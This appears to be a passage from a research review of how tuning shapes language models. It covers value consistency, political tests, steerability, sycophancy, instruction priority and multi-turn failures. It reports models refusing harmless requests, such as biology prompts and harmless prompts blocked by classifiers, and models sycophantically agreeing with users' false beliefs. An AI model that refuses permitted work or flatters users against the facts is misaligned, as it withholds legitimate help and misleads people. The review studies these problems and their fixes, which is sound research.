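Base models may appear more consistent because the score gives a smaller difference when a model reverses an uncertain answer. Suppose a base model gives "support" a probability of 55% on one question and 45% on a related one, while a tuned model goes from 95% to 5%. Both models reverse their preferred answer. The score is based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergence of each distribution from their midpoint. This divergence is 0.007 bits for the base model and 0.71 bits for the tuned one, about a hundred times as much.

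The stated maximum of 0.46 fits a scale based on the square root of this kind of divergence, computed with natural logarithms. On that scale, the two reversals would score about 0.035 and 0.38. A model that went from 67% support to 33% would score 0.12, the same as base Llama 3's average, even though its preferred answer had changed. A model whose answers are always close to an even split cannot score badly on any topic, so flat distributions could also explain the evenness across topics.

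Moore and colleagues do not control for this. They chose the measure partly because it distinguishes a model that is equally unsure every time from one that is certain of opposite answers. The distinction is sensible, but as a result, a model with no leaning counts as perfectly consistent.

Counting only the top answer gives a different result. Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026), in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, gave more than thirty open models questions from a European survey of values, using the survey's own human translations into eight languages. They asked each question in 5,760 versions, varying the language, answer order and small details of layout. On the first ten questions, only seven models gave their most common answer more than 40% of the time, and all seven were tuned. The most consistent, Llama 3.1 70B, gave its most common answer 59% of the time across all 24 questions, or 77% when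 the five options were merged into agree, neutral and disagree.

This shows that the comparison between base and tuned models can depend on how consistency is measured. It does not directly refute the earlier result, because Labat and colleagues did not measure agreement between related questions, and their test, which includes all 120 orders of the answers, also penalizes a model that prefers whichever option comes first. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) found a similar conflict between measures on paraphrased questions about cause and effect. Some pretrained models had a low divergence between wordings even though their rankings of the answers barely correlated, while a Qwen base model had a higher divergence but much more stable rankings.

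The evidence therefore does not prove that tuning makes models less consistent across related questions. There is better support for the finding that tuned models can give confident answers on opposite sides of the same topic.

### Multiple choice and essays

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) tested ten tuned models on the Political Compass Test. The test has 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned", and places people on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. It offers four answers, from strong disagreement to strong agreement, with no neutral option.

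Most earlier studies had told models they must choose one of the options. Without that instruction, four of the ten models never gave a valid answer, and even the most compliant model gave invalid answers about a quarter of the time. Of 100 invalid responses the researchers read, 95 included a statement that the model could not express an opinion, and 63 presented arguments for both sides. Only 6 were refusals to give any answer.

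Pressure to choose had different effects on different models. Adding "or I will lose my job" led GPT-3.5 to choose in most cases, had almost no effect on GPT-4, and made the Llama 2 models stop choosing. A model's answer under a particular kind of pressure may therefore be quite different from its default behaviour.

Röttger and colleagues then asked GPT-3.5 and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model for free text, such as a blog post that takes a clear stance. GPT-3.5 reversed its majority answer on 19 of the 62 propositions and Mistral on 23. Every reversal went from agreement in multiple choice to disagreement in free text. Random answers should have produced some reversals in the other direction. A general tendency to agree with listed statements, or to argue against propositions in free text, would explain the pattern better than a change of opinion on each subject.

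Wording also affected answers within each format. Across ten paraphrases, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 propositions in multiple choice and 13 in free text. One change of wording moved its score by 1.7 points on the economic axis and 2.5 on the social axis, more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test.

These results look much worse than those of Moore and colleagues, but that team mainly tested larger models, asked for arguments rather than a stance in the open-ended version, and gave partial credit for small changes in probability. More recently, *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) still found only a weak correlation between the values inferred from short answers and those inferred from long ones.

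### Abstract questions and real referendums

A model's questionnaire answers may also fail to predict how it judges a specific law. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) tested this with Swiss politics, using the Smartvote questionnaire, which asks about proposals such as a national minimum wage. Barmettler also gave flagship models of early 2026 the official summaries of 48 federal referendums and asked them to vote yes or no.

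On the Smartvote questionnaire, the models agreed most with left-wing parties. The correlation between a party's left-to-right position and a model's agreement with it averaged −0.77. On the referendums, it averaged +0.34, and most models agreed most with a centre party. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict its referendum votes, but eight usable models were too few to detect anything but a strong relationship.

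Barmettler's main explanation is that left-wing parties more often recommend change, so a model that tends to reject concrete changes will agree with them less often without becoming more right-wing. This fits Grok 4.20, which voted yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals and rejected progressive and conservative ones about equally often. It works less well as a general explanation, because only Grok and Mistral voted no significantly more than half the time. Either way, calling these models left-leaning based on their questionnaire answers would give a misleading picture of their referendum votes.

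### The same question in another language

Barmettler also presented each referendum in Switzerland's four national languages, using the government's own texts. The table shows five of the eight models.

| Model | Same answer in every language | Yes votes in German, French, Italian, Romansh |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 48%, 48%, 46%, 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94% | 50%, 46%, 50%, 48% |
| Grok 4.20 | 83% | 6%, 17%, 10%, 13% |
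| Llama 4 Maverick | 58% | 65%, 54%, 94%, 58% |
| Mistral Large | 50% | 17%, 19%, 38%, 82% |

Grok's 83% is less impressive because it voted no so often. It would give the same answer in all four languages about 61% of the time even if its votes in each language were independent. For GPT-5.4, the corresponding figure is only 13%. Mistral's 82% in Romansh excludes the 42% of votes on which it refused to answer.

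GPT-5.4 may be consistent across languages partly because it memorized the referendum results. When prompted in German, it voted for the real outcome in 98% of the referendums, and a model that recalled the results would tend to vote the same way in every language. Barmettler found no significant drop in agreement with the outcome for referendums held after the models' release, but there were few of these.

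Studies of ordinary political questionnaires disagree about how much the language of the questionnaire affects models' answers. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave the Political Compass to five models, including GPT-5.2, in English, Spanish and French. On each axis, four or five of the ten pairs of models changed order when the language changed from English. The general pattern remained with independent translations, but the wording and the questionnaire affected the size of a shift and sometimes its direction.

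Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, found hardly any differences in models' political opinions between the same three languages plus German and Italian. They used 239 statements from European voting guides and kept only the six of fifteen models whose answers were reasonably stable across wordings. The clearest exception was environmental protection, which the models supported more in German, Spanish and Italian than in English. Training two models with DPO on English political texts shifted the models' opinions almost equally in all five languages. At least these models do not seem to store political opinions separately for each language.

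The two studies can both be right, because a small shift can reverse the ranking of models with similar scores even when average differences between languages are slight. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports shifts of roughly 0.5 to 0.8 compass points across 14 languages, which usually did not move a model out of the political region specified in its prompt. A change of wording shifted GPT-3.5 by more than this.

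Studies limited to major Western languages may miss larger differences between languages. In *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026), average political scores were close to zero in Spanish and French but −2.2 in Persian and +1.2 in Northern Sotho. A model with little training text in a language may misread some statements, and those errors would count as political opinions in its score.

### From inconsistent answers to absent values

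Some people conclude from results like these that language models have no values. The argument runs as follows.

1. To hold a value is to judge by it wherever it applies.
2. A model that judged by a value would give the same answer when only the wording, format or language changed.
3. Models' answers change in just these cases.
4. Therefore, models do not hold values.

The first two premises may be too strict, because people's answers also shift with the wording of a question. The human participants in the 2024 study were less consistent than the large models, and few would conclude that those people had no values. Röttger and colleagues reply that models are far less stable than people. The 2024 comparison does not settle this, because people could answer only yes or no, while models got credit for intermediate probabilities, which made people look less consistent than they would have if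 both had been scored the same way.

The second premise also assumes that the change should not affect the answer. That is reasonable for a paraphrase. But a request for an opinion piece gives the model a role as well as a format, and a writer can argue for a position without holding it. A translation may also change what a statement means to its readers.

The third premise is true of only some topics. GPT-3.5 contradicted itself across wordings on 23 of 62 propositions, so the conclusion goes beyond the evidence. Inconsistent answers about euthanasia are a reason to doubt that a model has a view on euthanasia, but not that it has one on women's rights. Röttger and colleagues place the models they tested somewhere between a single stable persona and a mixture of many, and recommend making claims about a model's values in particular settings rather than in general.

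Consistency doesn't prove that a model has values, since a program that answered no to every question would be perfectly consistent. Moore and colleagues treat consistency as necessary but not sufficient for having a value, and they leave open whether models have beliefs at all. Still, if a model's answer on a topic depends on the format, one questionnaire cannot establish its view on that topic.

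### Why tuning affects topics unevenly

The training data may cover some topics much better than others. A hundred examples that support equal pay would train a model to take the same side on similar questions, while on a topic with few examples the model would stay closer to the base model's mixture of views. Moore and colleagues could not test this because the developers of the models they studied had not published the tuning data.

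Disagreement among judges could have a similar effect, because preference training amplifies majorities. Suppose a model starts out equally likely to give either answer and is trained to the optimum with β = 0.1. It will support equal rights almost every time, whether 80% or 70% of judges do. But if 55% of judges favour the supportive answer on one euthanasia question and 45% on another, the model will support euthanasia 88% of the time on the first question and 12% on the second. Judges' support differs by ten points in both examples, but the difference reverses the model's usual answer only on euthanasia. This would produce the pattern seen in the tuned Llama 3, though nobody has shown that it is the cause.

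Developers may also want different behaviour on different topics. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) judges answers by whether they respect the consensus on matters of global consensus, and whether they stay neutral and cover several mainstream views on contested matters. Training on a rule like this would make a model take sides on some questions and not on others. The sample replies in *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) show much the same pattern. Claude declines to take a side on abortion, but the models take a clear stance on more straightforward statements. If a model has been trained this way, a forced-choice test on a contested topic requires it to take a side, which its training discouraged.

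Neutral answers and refusals can also make a model look more consistent than it is. *VAL-Bench* (2025) presents controversies from opposite sides and checks whether a model expresses the same values both times. Models that often refused avoided expressing values, while models that answered more openly risked contradicting themselves. Newer models may become more consistent as tuning becomes broader. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that the value profiles of later and larger Qwen models were more tightly clustered. This shows less variation, but not that answers to related questions are consistent with each other.

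### Harmless requests that models refuse

Safety training can make a model refuse a harmless request, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, because it contains alarming words. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) traces part of this problem to stock phrases. If every response to a harmful request in the training data opens with the same apology, training makes those few words more likely and can tie them to surface features of the requests. Models trained on responses that explained what was wrong with the request, without the stock refusal, refused fewer harmless requests. The repetition itself seems to matter, because even a neutral stock opening with no mention of safety led to more mistaken refusals than explanations alone.

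Models refuse requests on some subjects much more often than on others. *RefusalBench* (2026) includes twelve harmless biology prompts, each tried five times in five framings. Claude Opus 4.7 refused between 83% and 100% of the time, depending on the framing, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 between 42% and 62%. Sonnet's range amounts to a difference of two or three prompts, so the evidence that refusal rates are high is stronger than the evidence that framing affects them. Developers may accept unnecessary refusals in biology because answering a dangerous request could do great harm.

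Refusal rates also depend on the task and the required answer format. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), which tested older models, Llama 2 13B refused 74% of requests to judge whether a text was offensive if the prompt did not insist on an answer. When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, how strictly the prompt required an answer made little or no difference to refusals.

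Some mistaken refusals in current products come from a separate classifier, which some developers run to block requests before the tuned model receives them. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) measures the two sources of refusal separately on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. The classifier therefore caused nearly three quarters of the mistaken refusals, which a study that counted only the total would have attributed to the model's training.

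Refusals can also depend on language and context. In Barmettler's study, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to vote on 98% of the referendums when given a short summary in German, but on only 54% when the summary was in Romansh. When given the full German text, including the arguments on both sides, it refused to vote on 13%. The political subject was the same each time, so a rule about sensitive topics cannot by itself explain the difference.

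## How tuned models respond to context and conversation

Tuned models can respond differently when a prompt includes extra information, such as the arguments on both sides of a referendum, which can be a good reason to do so. A user's guess at the answer to a factual question can also change what they write, although it usually isn't a good reason to respond differently.

### Context that should and should not matter

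Whether context should affect a response depends on the request.

| Added context | Request | Should the response change? |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm vegan." | Suggest something for dinner. | Yes, to a dish without animal products |
| "I'm vegan." | How much iron is in spinach? | No |
| "I think the answer is yes, but I'm really not sure." | Can muscle turn into fat? | The wording may change to address the guess, but the answer is still no |
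| A system message that allows only one haiku per response | Write me three haiku. | Yes, to a single haiku |

A low rate of agreement with false claims is good only if the same model still responds to context that matters. A model that ignored everything except the question would never defer to a user's mistaken guess, but it would also recommend steak to a vegan. If it instead went along with everything the user said, it would adopt any perspective on request but also confirm any error.

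A base model has little reason to treat a user's stated diet differently from a user's mistaken guess, because both are evidence about how the conversation is likely to continue. Tuning has to teach the difference, and it can fail by producing a model that ignores the diet or one that goes along with the guess.

### Training toward one side of a disagreement

Dierking and colleagues tested whether a model trained toward one view can still adopt another on request. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable actions, such as planning a trip in detail or keeping the itinerary open. The questions cover six dimensions on which cultures differ, and each dimension has two opposite poles, such as individualism and collectivism.

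The researchers trained separate copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 toward each pole of each dimension, making twelve copies per model. They used supervised tuning on all three models, and also used DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1. The paper calls each starting version a "base model", although GPT-4.1 mini, at least, was already tuned.

Training used 1,417 of the questions. The other 1,536 were used for testing, and 826 of them were about work or family, two topics absent from training.

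- Default behaviour is the share of questions on which the model prefers the trained pole's answer when the prompt names no perspective.
- Steerability is the share on which the model gives the requested answer when the prompt describes a pole and tells the model to answer accordingly. A question counts only if the model follows the instruction for both poles.
- Recognition is the share on which the model can pick out the answer that expresses a described pole. Again, it must succeed for both.

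The table shows the averages for the twelve copies of Llama 3.1 on the test questions. The last column comes from a later repair, in which the trained copies received further training on recognition only.

| | Before training | After supervised tuning | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained pole chosen by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerability | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognition | 76% | 11% | 94% |

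The first figure has to be 50%, because half the copies would be trained toward each pole. The scoring rule makes the fall in steerability look especially severe. A model that always chose the trained answer would follow half of all instructions but have a steerability of zero. The copies came close to this, because when steering failed, they chose the trained answer whichever pole the prompt asked for.

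The effect carried over to new topics. On questions about work and family, the copies chose the trained pole 99% of the time by default and were steerable on 1% of questions. They had evidently learned a general preference, such as favoring individual choice, and not just answers to particular kinds of question.

The effect also carried over to free text, but much less strongly. The researchers removed the two options, let Llama respond in its own words, and had another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rate each response on a seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral. By default, the average rating moved from 4.00 to 6.09, towards the trained pole. When the prompt asked for the opposite view, the score for expressing that view fell from 6.28 to 5.12. Its lowest value was 4.89, so the responses still leaned towards the requested side on average. At that point, the same copies had a multiple-choice steerability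 of 0.7%.

A multiple-choice test can therefore greatly overstate how much a model has lost. The copies could usually still argue for the opposing view, although they almost never selected it. But the average of 4.89 may hide many responses that argued for the wrong side, since the researchers sampled only one response per question and instruction.

### "Can't" and "won't"

A model may fail to adopt a requested view because it cannot identify which answer matches that view, which the paper calls a "can't" failure. In a "won't" failure, the model can identify the matching answer but gives a different one. The recognition and steering prompts are identical apart from the task, so a failure counts as "won't" when the model passes the recognition test on a question but fails the steering test. Most failures in the experiment were "can't" failures, and only a small share were "won't" failures.

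Failing the recognition test doesn't show that a model can't tell the views apart. A model that has learned to choose the trained answer whenever it sees these two options will fail even if it still has the knowledge to distinguish them. The free-text responses suggest that much of this knowledge survived. A model can also be steerable without passing the test. Before training, Llama was steerable on 88% of questions but passed the recognition test on only 76%, so on at least 12% it gave the requested answers without matching both views to their answers in the test.

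In their most useful result, Dierking and colleagues restored steerability in the fully trained copies of Llama by training them further on recognition questions about both poles. Although this training included no instructions to adopt a view, steerability returned to 95%, and the default answers stayed on the trained pole for 90% of questions. In free text, the copies followed instructions toward either pole better than the starting model had, scoring 6.63 against 6.28, while their default responses still leaned toward the trained pole, at 5.44.

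The repair worked better on some copies than on others. The copy trained toward short-term orientation kept its default on only 35% of questions. Another copy, trained to favour cooperation over competition, gave valid free-text responses only 21% of the time. The researchers also warn that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so practice on one may have directly helped with the other. A simpler explanation may be that recognition training breaks a habit of always choosing the same answer, because each of the two answers is correct equally often.

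A second experiment gives further reason to doubt that lost recognition explains lost steerability. The researchers repeated the supervised tuning with political survey questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans hold opposite majority views. During this training, recognition rose from 13% to 33% while steerability fell from 46% to 31%. Recognition training then raised recognition to 64% and steerability to 66%, so it evidently improves steerability even when a loss of recognition did not cause the decline.

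The starting model in this experiment already chose the liberal group's answer on 82% of the political questions and was steerable on fewer than half of them. Poor steerability can therefore occur without the kind of training the researchers added.

### Strong defaults without lost steerability

A strong default and low steerability often appeared together, but the DPO experiment shows that a model can have a strong default and still be steerable. With a strong KL penalty (β = 2), GPT-4.1 mini chose the trained pole almost every time by default and was still steerable on more than 80% of questions. With a weaker penalty (β = 0.05), which let training change the model more, its default was about as strong but its steerability fell below 25%.

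The RLHF results are harder to interpret because multiple-choice and free-text steerability responded differently to the penalty. With a weaker penalty, the default moved to the trained pole on more questions (52% at β = 0.2, 69% at β = 0.05 and 90% at β = 0.02), and multiple-choice steerability declined faster. In free text, a weaker penalty did not mean lower steerability (the final score for following instructions was 4.31 at β = 0.1 and 5.38 at β = 0.001). Steerability there declined mainly with longer training.

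One likely reason is that the penalty covered only the relative probabilities of the two listed answers, so it could keep that ratio stable while the rest of the model's behaviour changed. At β = 0.1, the trained copies gave the two answer letters a combined probability of only 13%, so even the multiple-choice figures at that setting reflect a small part of the distribution.

The researchers also mixed disagreement into the preference data. When 75% of the training questions favoured one pole and 25% the other, the default at the weakest penalty was as one-sided as with unanimous data (93% against 92%). With a 55:45 split, the figure was 70%. The reward model had already generalized the majority's view to nearly every question before RLHF began, which adds a step to the majority amplification that the reweighting formula predicts.

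Unlike the models in this experiment, deployed models are trained on many objectives and values at once, and Dierking and colleagues say that their design is not meant to describe such models. They also ran each configuration only once, so the role of chance is unknown. The experiment is good evidence that one-sided training can reduce steerability, but it gives no estimate of how much steerability any commercial assistant has lost.

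Studies of released models have found similar results, but with less control over the cause. According to Dierking and colleagues, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) found that instruction-tuned models were less steerable than their base models across a broad range of tasks. Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that during instruction tuning, models relied first more and then less on information in the prompt that contradicted facts they had memorized.

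Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to keep training from making the default one-sided. A developer specifies a target, such as an even split between two views, and adds a penalty with weight η for departing from it. At the optimum, the probability of each view lies between its RLHF value and the target:

p(view) is proportional to p_RLHF(view)^(1 − a) × target(view)^a, where a = η / (β + η)

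Suppose RLHF alone would produce one view 98% of the time, the target is an even split, and η equals β. Then a is one half, the odds fall from 49:1 to 7:1, and the favoured view appears 87.5% of the time. The mix of responses within each view does not change. In two preliminary runs, a practical version moved the default closer to its target on one dimension while training raised the reward on another. The researchers have not yet shown that the method preserves steerability.

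### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with a user's stated or implied opinion even when it conflicts with the facts or sound judgement. In probability terms, it is how much more likely a wrong answer becomes when the user suggests it than when the prompt is neutral. The neutral prompt is needed for comparison because a model may give the same wrong answer without the suggestion, in which case the error reflects missing knowledge rather than sycophancy.

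In 2023, Sharma, Tong and colleagues published an influential early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. In one test, they added an opinion to an ordinary question, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". In another, they waited for the model's answer and then objected, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" They also examined the preferences behind the training and found that responses matching the user's beliefs were more likely to be preferred, even after they controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

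This made preference training a natural suspect, but it didn't explain when training would make sycophancy worse. Itai Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a condition from the formula for the optimum. (Itai Shapira also co-led the steerability study, and is not the Shapira of the game experiments.) If every response either agrees with the user's false belief or corrects it, then:

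p_opt(agree) / p_opt(correct) = p_start(agree) / p_start(correct) × M_agree / M_correct

M_agree is the average of exp(reward / β) over the starting model's agreeing responses, and M_correct is the same average over its corrections. Sycophancy increases exactly when M_agree is larger than M_correct.

Suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and every agreeing response has a reward 0.1 higher than every correction. Tuning raises agreement to 40% at β = 0.1 and to 65% at β = 0.05. If the starting model agrees only 0.1% of the time, the same reward gap at β = 0.1 raises agreement to 0.3%. A biased reward therefore increases agreement with false beliefs most when the starting model is unsure.

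Stronger training can reduce sycophancy, even with a reward that favours agreement at first. Suppose every agreeing response has a reward of 1, while nine in ten corrections have a reward of 0 and the tenth has a reward of 2. A model that starts at 50% agreement reaches 62% at β = 1 but falls to 6% at β = 0.2, because stronger optimization favours the few excellent corrections. The paper's title is too general, because RLHF can amplify or reduce sycophancy depending on the reward.

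The other part of the argument concerns the judges. In the Bradley-Terry model, the average reward gap between agreement and correction equals the average log-odds that judges prefer agreement, so agreement can win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses each beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, but its average reward is slightly lower than correction's.

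Judges might favour agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. If they share the misconception, the bias towards agreement should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses. Itai Shapira and colleagues proposed this as a conjecture but did not test it.

They tested how often rewards favour agreement. For each question from Sharma and colleagues' test, a model wrote 64 responses with a system message instructing it to support the user's view and 64 with one instructing it to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the responses. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the responses written to support the user's view had the higher average reward. This happened slightly more often when the user objected, for example with "Are you sure?", than when the user made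 a tentative suggestion.

These reward models favoured correction on most prompts, but they favoured agreement on a large share for questions that have a known answer. Tone may partly explain this. The system message for agreement also told the model not to acknowledge that the user could be wrong, which produces confident, encouraging text, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment. A few prompts are also poor tests of accuracy, such as one that asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

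To test the prediction about training, the researchers sampled several responses from another model and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of samples grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward model had scored agreement higher and fell on the others. The selection rule nearly guarantees this, but the reward gaps came from a different model's responses, so the bias seems to belong to the reward model and not to one set of texts. A version of Llama 3 8B trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the supervised version it started from. The researchers report that comparison only for all prompts together, so it doesn't show whether the reward gap on each prompt predicted the change.

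As a remedy, they propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of each response that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents an increase in sycophancy is β × log(M_agree / M_correct). In the first example, this is 0.1, equal to the reward gap. They did not train a model this way, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy with a similar penalty when choosing among sampled responses.

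This penalty is hard to apply because software must detect both that the model is agreeing and that the belief is false. Penalizing all agreement would push the model to contradict users who are right. It might also make the model less steerable, since a user who asks for the case for a position wants the model to argue for it.

### Which instruction takes priority

A tuned model may receive instructions from the company that trained it, from a developer who built a product on it, and from the user. It may also read text from web pages and tools, which can contain instructions that nobody in the conversation wrote. The chat template labels who supplied each message but does not determine whose instructions the model should follow.

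OpenAI's public Model Spec sets out how its models should handle conflicting instructions. Each rule and instruction has an authority level, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the model should follow the higher level when two conflict. A request for help making a bomb conflicts with a hard rule, which neither users nor developers can override. A request for an insulting "roast" conflicts only with a default against abuse, so the model should generally comply. The February 2025 version ranked platform rules first, followed by developer instructions, user instructions, guidelines and untrusted text, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

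The document also covers context that should not change an answer. An update on 18 August 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

Developers train models to follow this ranking by using examples of conflicting instructions. Wallace and colleagues (2024) built examples in which a lower-priority instruction contradicts a higher-priority one and the desired response follows the higher. When a system message and a user message conflict, each update makes the response that obeys the system message more likely and the one that obeys the user less likely. Since the two instructions can be equally clear, the model can reduce its loss only by using the role labels.

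*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reviews later methods. One of them, by Wu and colleagues (2025), adds a learned signal to every token's representation to mark it as system, user or data, instead of relying on markers between messages. Other methods use reinforcement learning on conflicts between instructions, or train only the parts of the network that respond most to those conflicts.

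Testing whether a model prioritizes instructions correctly requires more than testing whether it follows them. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes instruction following (whether a model satisfies an instruction) from hierarchy (which instruction prevails). *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) separates the two by giving the model the same task with and without a contradictory, lower-priority instruction. Any drop in the score measures the effect of the conflict.

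*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* summarizes IHEval, a 2025 test by Zhang and colleagues in which models performed much worse when instructions of different rank conflicted. Stating the ranking in the prompt helped little, which suggests that the problem was not only that models didn't know it. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise found that, in coding tasks with many levels of authority, models lost more points by following the wrong style instruction than by writing code that failed.

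OpenAI's models have improved on a broader test. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the test's 596 short conversations, which cover every text-related section of the Model Spec. In one, the developer tells the model to respond with a single haiku no matter what, and the user asks for three to choose from, so only a response with one haiku complies.

| Model | Compliance with the Model Spec |
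|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

These scores cover honesty, style and safety as well as priority among instructions. Guo and Wolfe report that models also improved in respecting the ranking of instructions, but the overall scores don't show by how much. The automated grader was GPT-5 Thinking, which also had the highest score, so it may have been lenient with responses like its own. With 596 prompts, a gap of two points could easily be due to chance. The increase since GPT-4o is probably real, though older models were trained under earlier versions of the rules. The prompts are also everyday requests that don't deliberately try to trick the model, so they are a much easier test than a malicious web page.

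### Requests spread over several turns

People often explain what they want bit by bit. The final answer should depend on everything they have said, not on how many messages they took to say it. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested whether this holds by splitting complete requests, such as a school problem about making snowballs, across several messages.

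1. How long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight?
2. He is preparing for a fight with his sister.
3. He can make 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He wants 60 in total.
5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

After the fourth message, a model can calculate that Jay needs 3 hours. The fifth message changes the answer to 5 hours, because eight snowballs melt every hour and Jay gains only 12 an hour. A model that keeps its earlier answer will be wrong even though it now has all the information.

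The researchers prepared 90 to 120 split requests for each of six tasks, including programming, database queries and mathematics. A small model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. The 15 models under test were not told that more information would follow. In another condition, the models received all the pieces at once as a list, to check whether splitting the requests had lost information or made them harder to understand.

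Models scored 90% on average when they received the complete request at the start and 65% when they received it over several turns, a drop of 25 percentage points, or 28% of the original score. The paper's abstract gives an average drop of 39% and a figure caption gives 35%, perhaps because they average the relative losses differently. All 15 models did worse, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the drop appeared even in two-turn conversations.

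Unlike a single request, the setup let a model fail several times and still succeed, because the software checked each attempted answer and stopped at the first correct one. Every conversation also eventually supplied all the necessary information. Laban and colleagues therefore expect models to do worse in real conversations. However, a simulated user who never points out a mistake may be less helpful than a real one. The researchers checked several hundred conversations by hand and found that simulation errors disadvantaged the model in less than 2% of them, far too few to explain the drop.

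Most of the loss was in reliability. The researchers ran each conversation repeatedly and compared the best and worst outcomes. The best were only somewhat worse than with a complete request, but the gap between best and worst grew considerably. The models could often still solve the tasks, but whether they did depended much more on how a particular conversation went.

Laban and colleagues found that models tended to propose full solutions too early, fill gaps with assumptions, and rely too heavily on their own earlier attempts. That reliance fits the finding that tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears in their own turn. It is also hard to correct alongside sycophancy, in which models give up answers too easily. A model with a correct answer should keep it when the user asks "Are you sure?", which adds no information, but should start again when the user adds a fact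 such as "two melt every 15 minutes." Training a model only to keep its answers, or only to give them up, would reduce one of these problems and worsen the other.

The experiments with the Assistant Axis showed that long conversations can also move a model away from its usual persona, but the snowball problem can occur without such a change. Tuning may contribute to the problem, since judges who compare single responses have little reason to prefer a question about missing details to a complete answer. This is a guess, because the study did not compare base models with their tuned versions. The newest models it tested date from the first half of 2025, and its figures may not hold for those of 2026. OpenAI's compliance scores do not supply the missing evidence, because Guo and Wolfe used short conversations and only plan to test longer ones.
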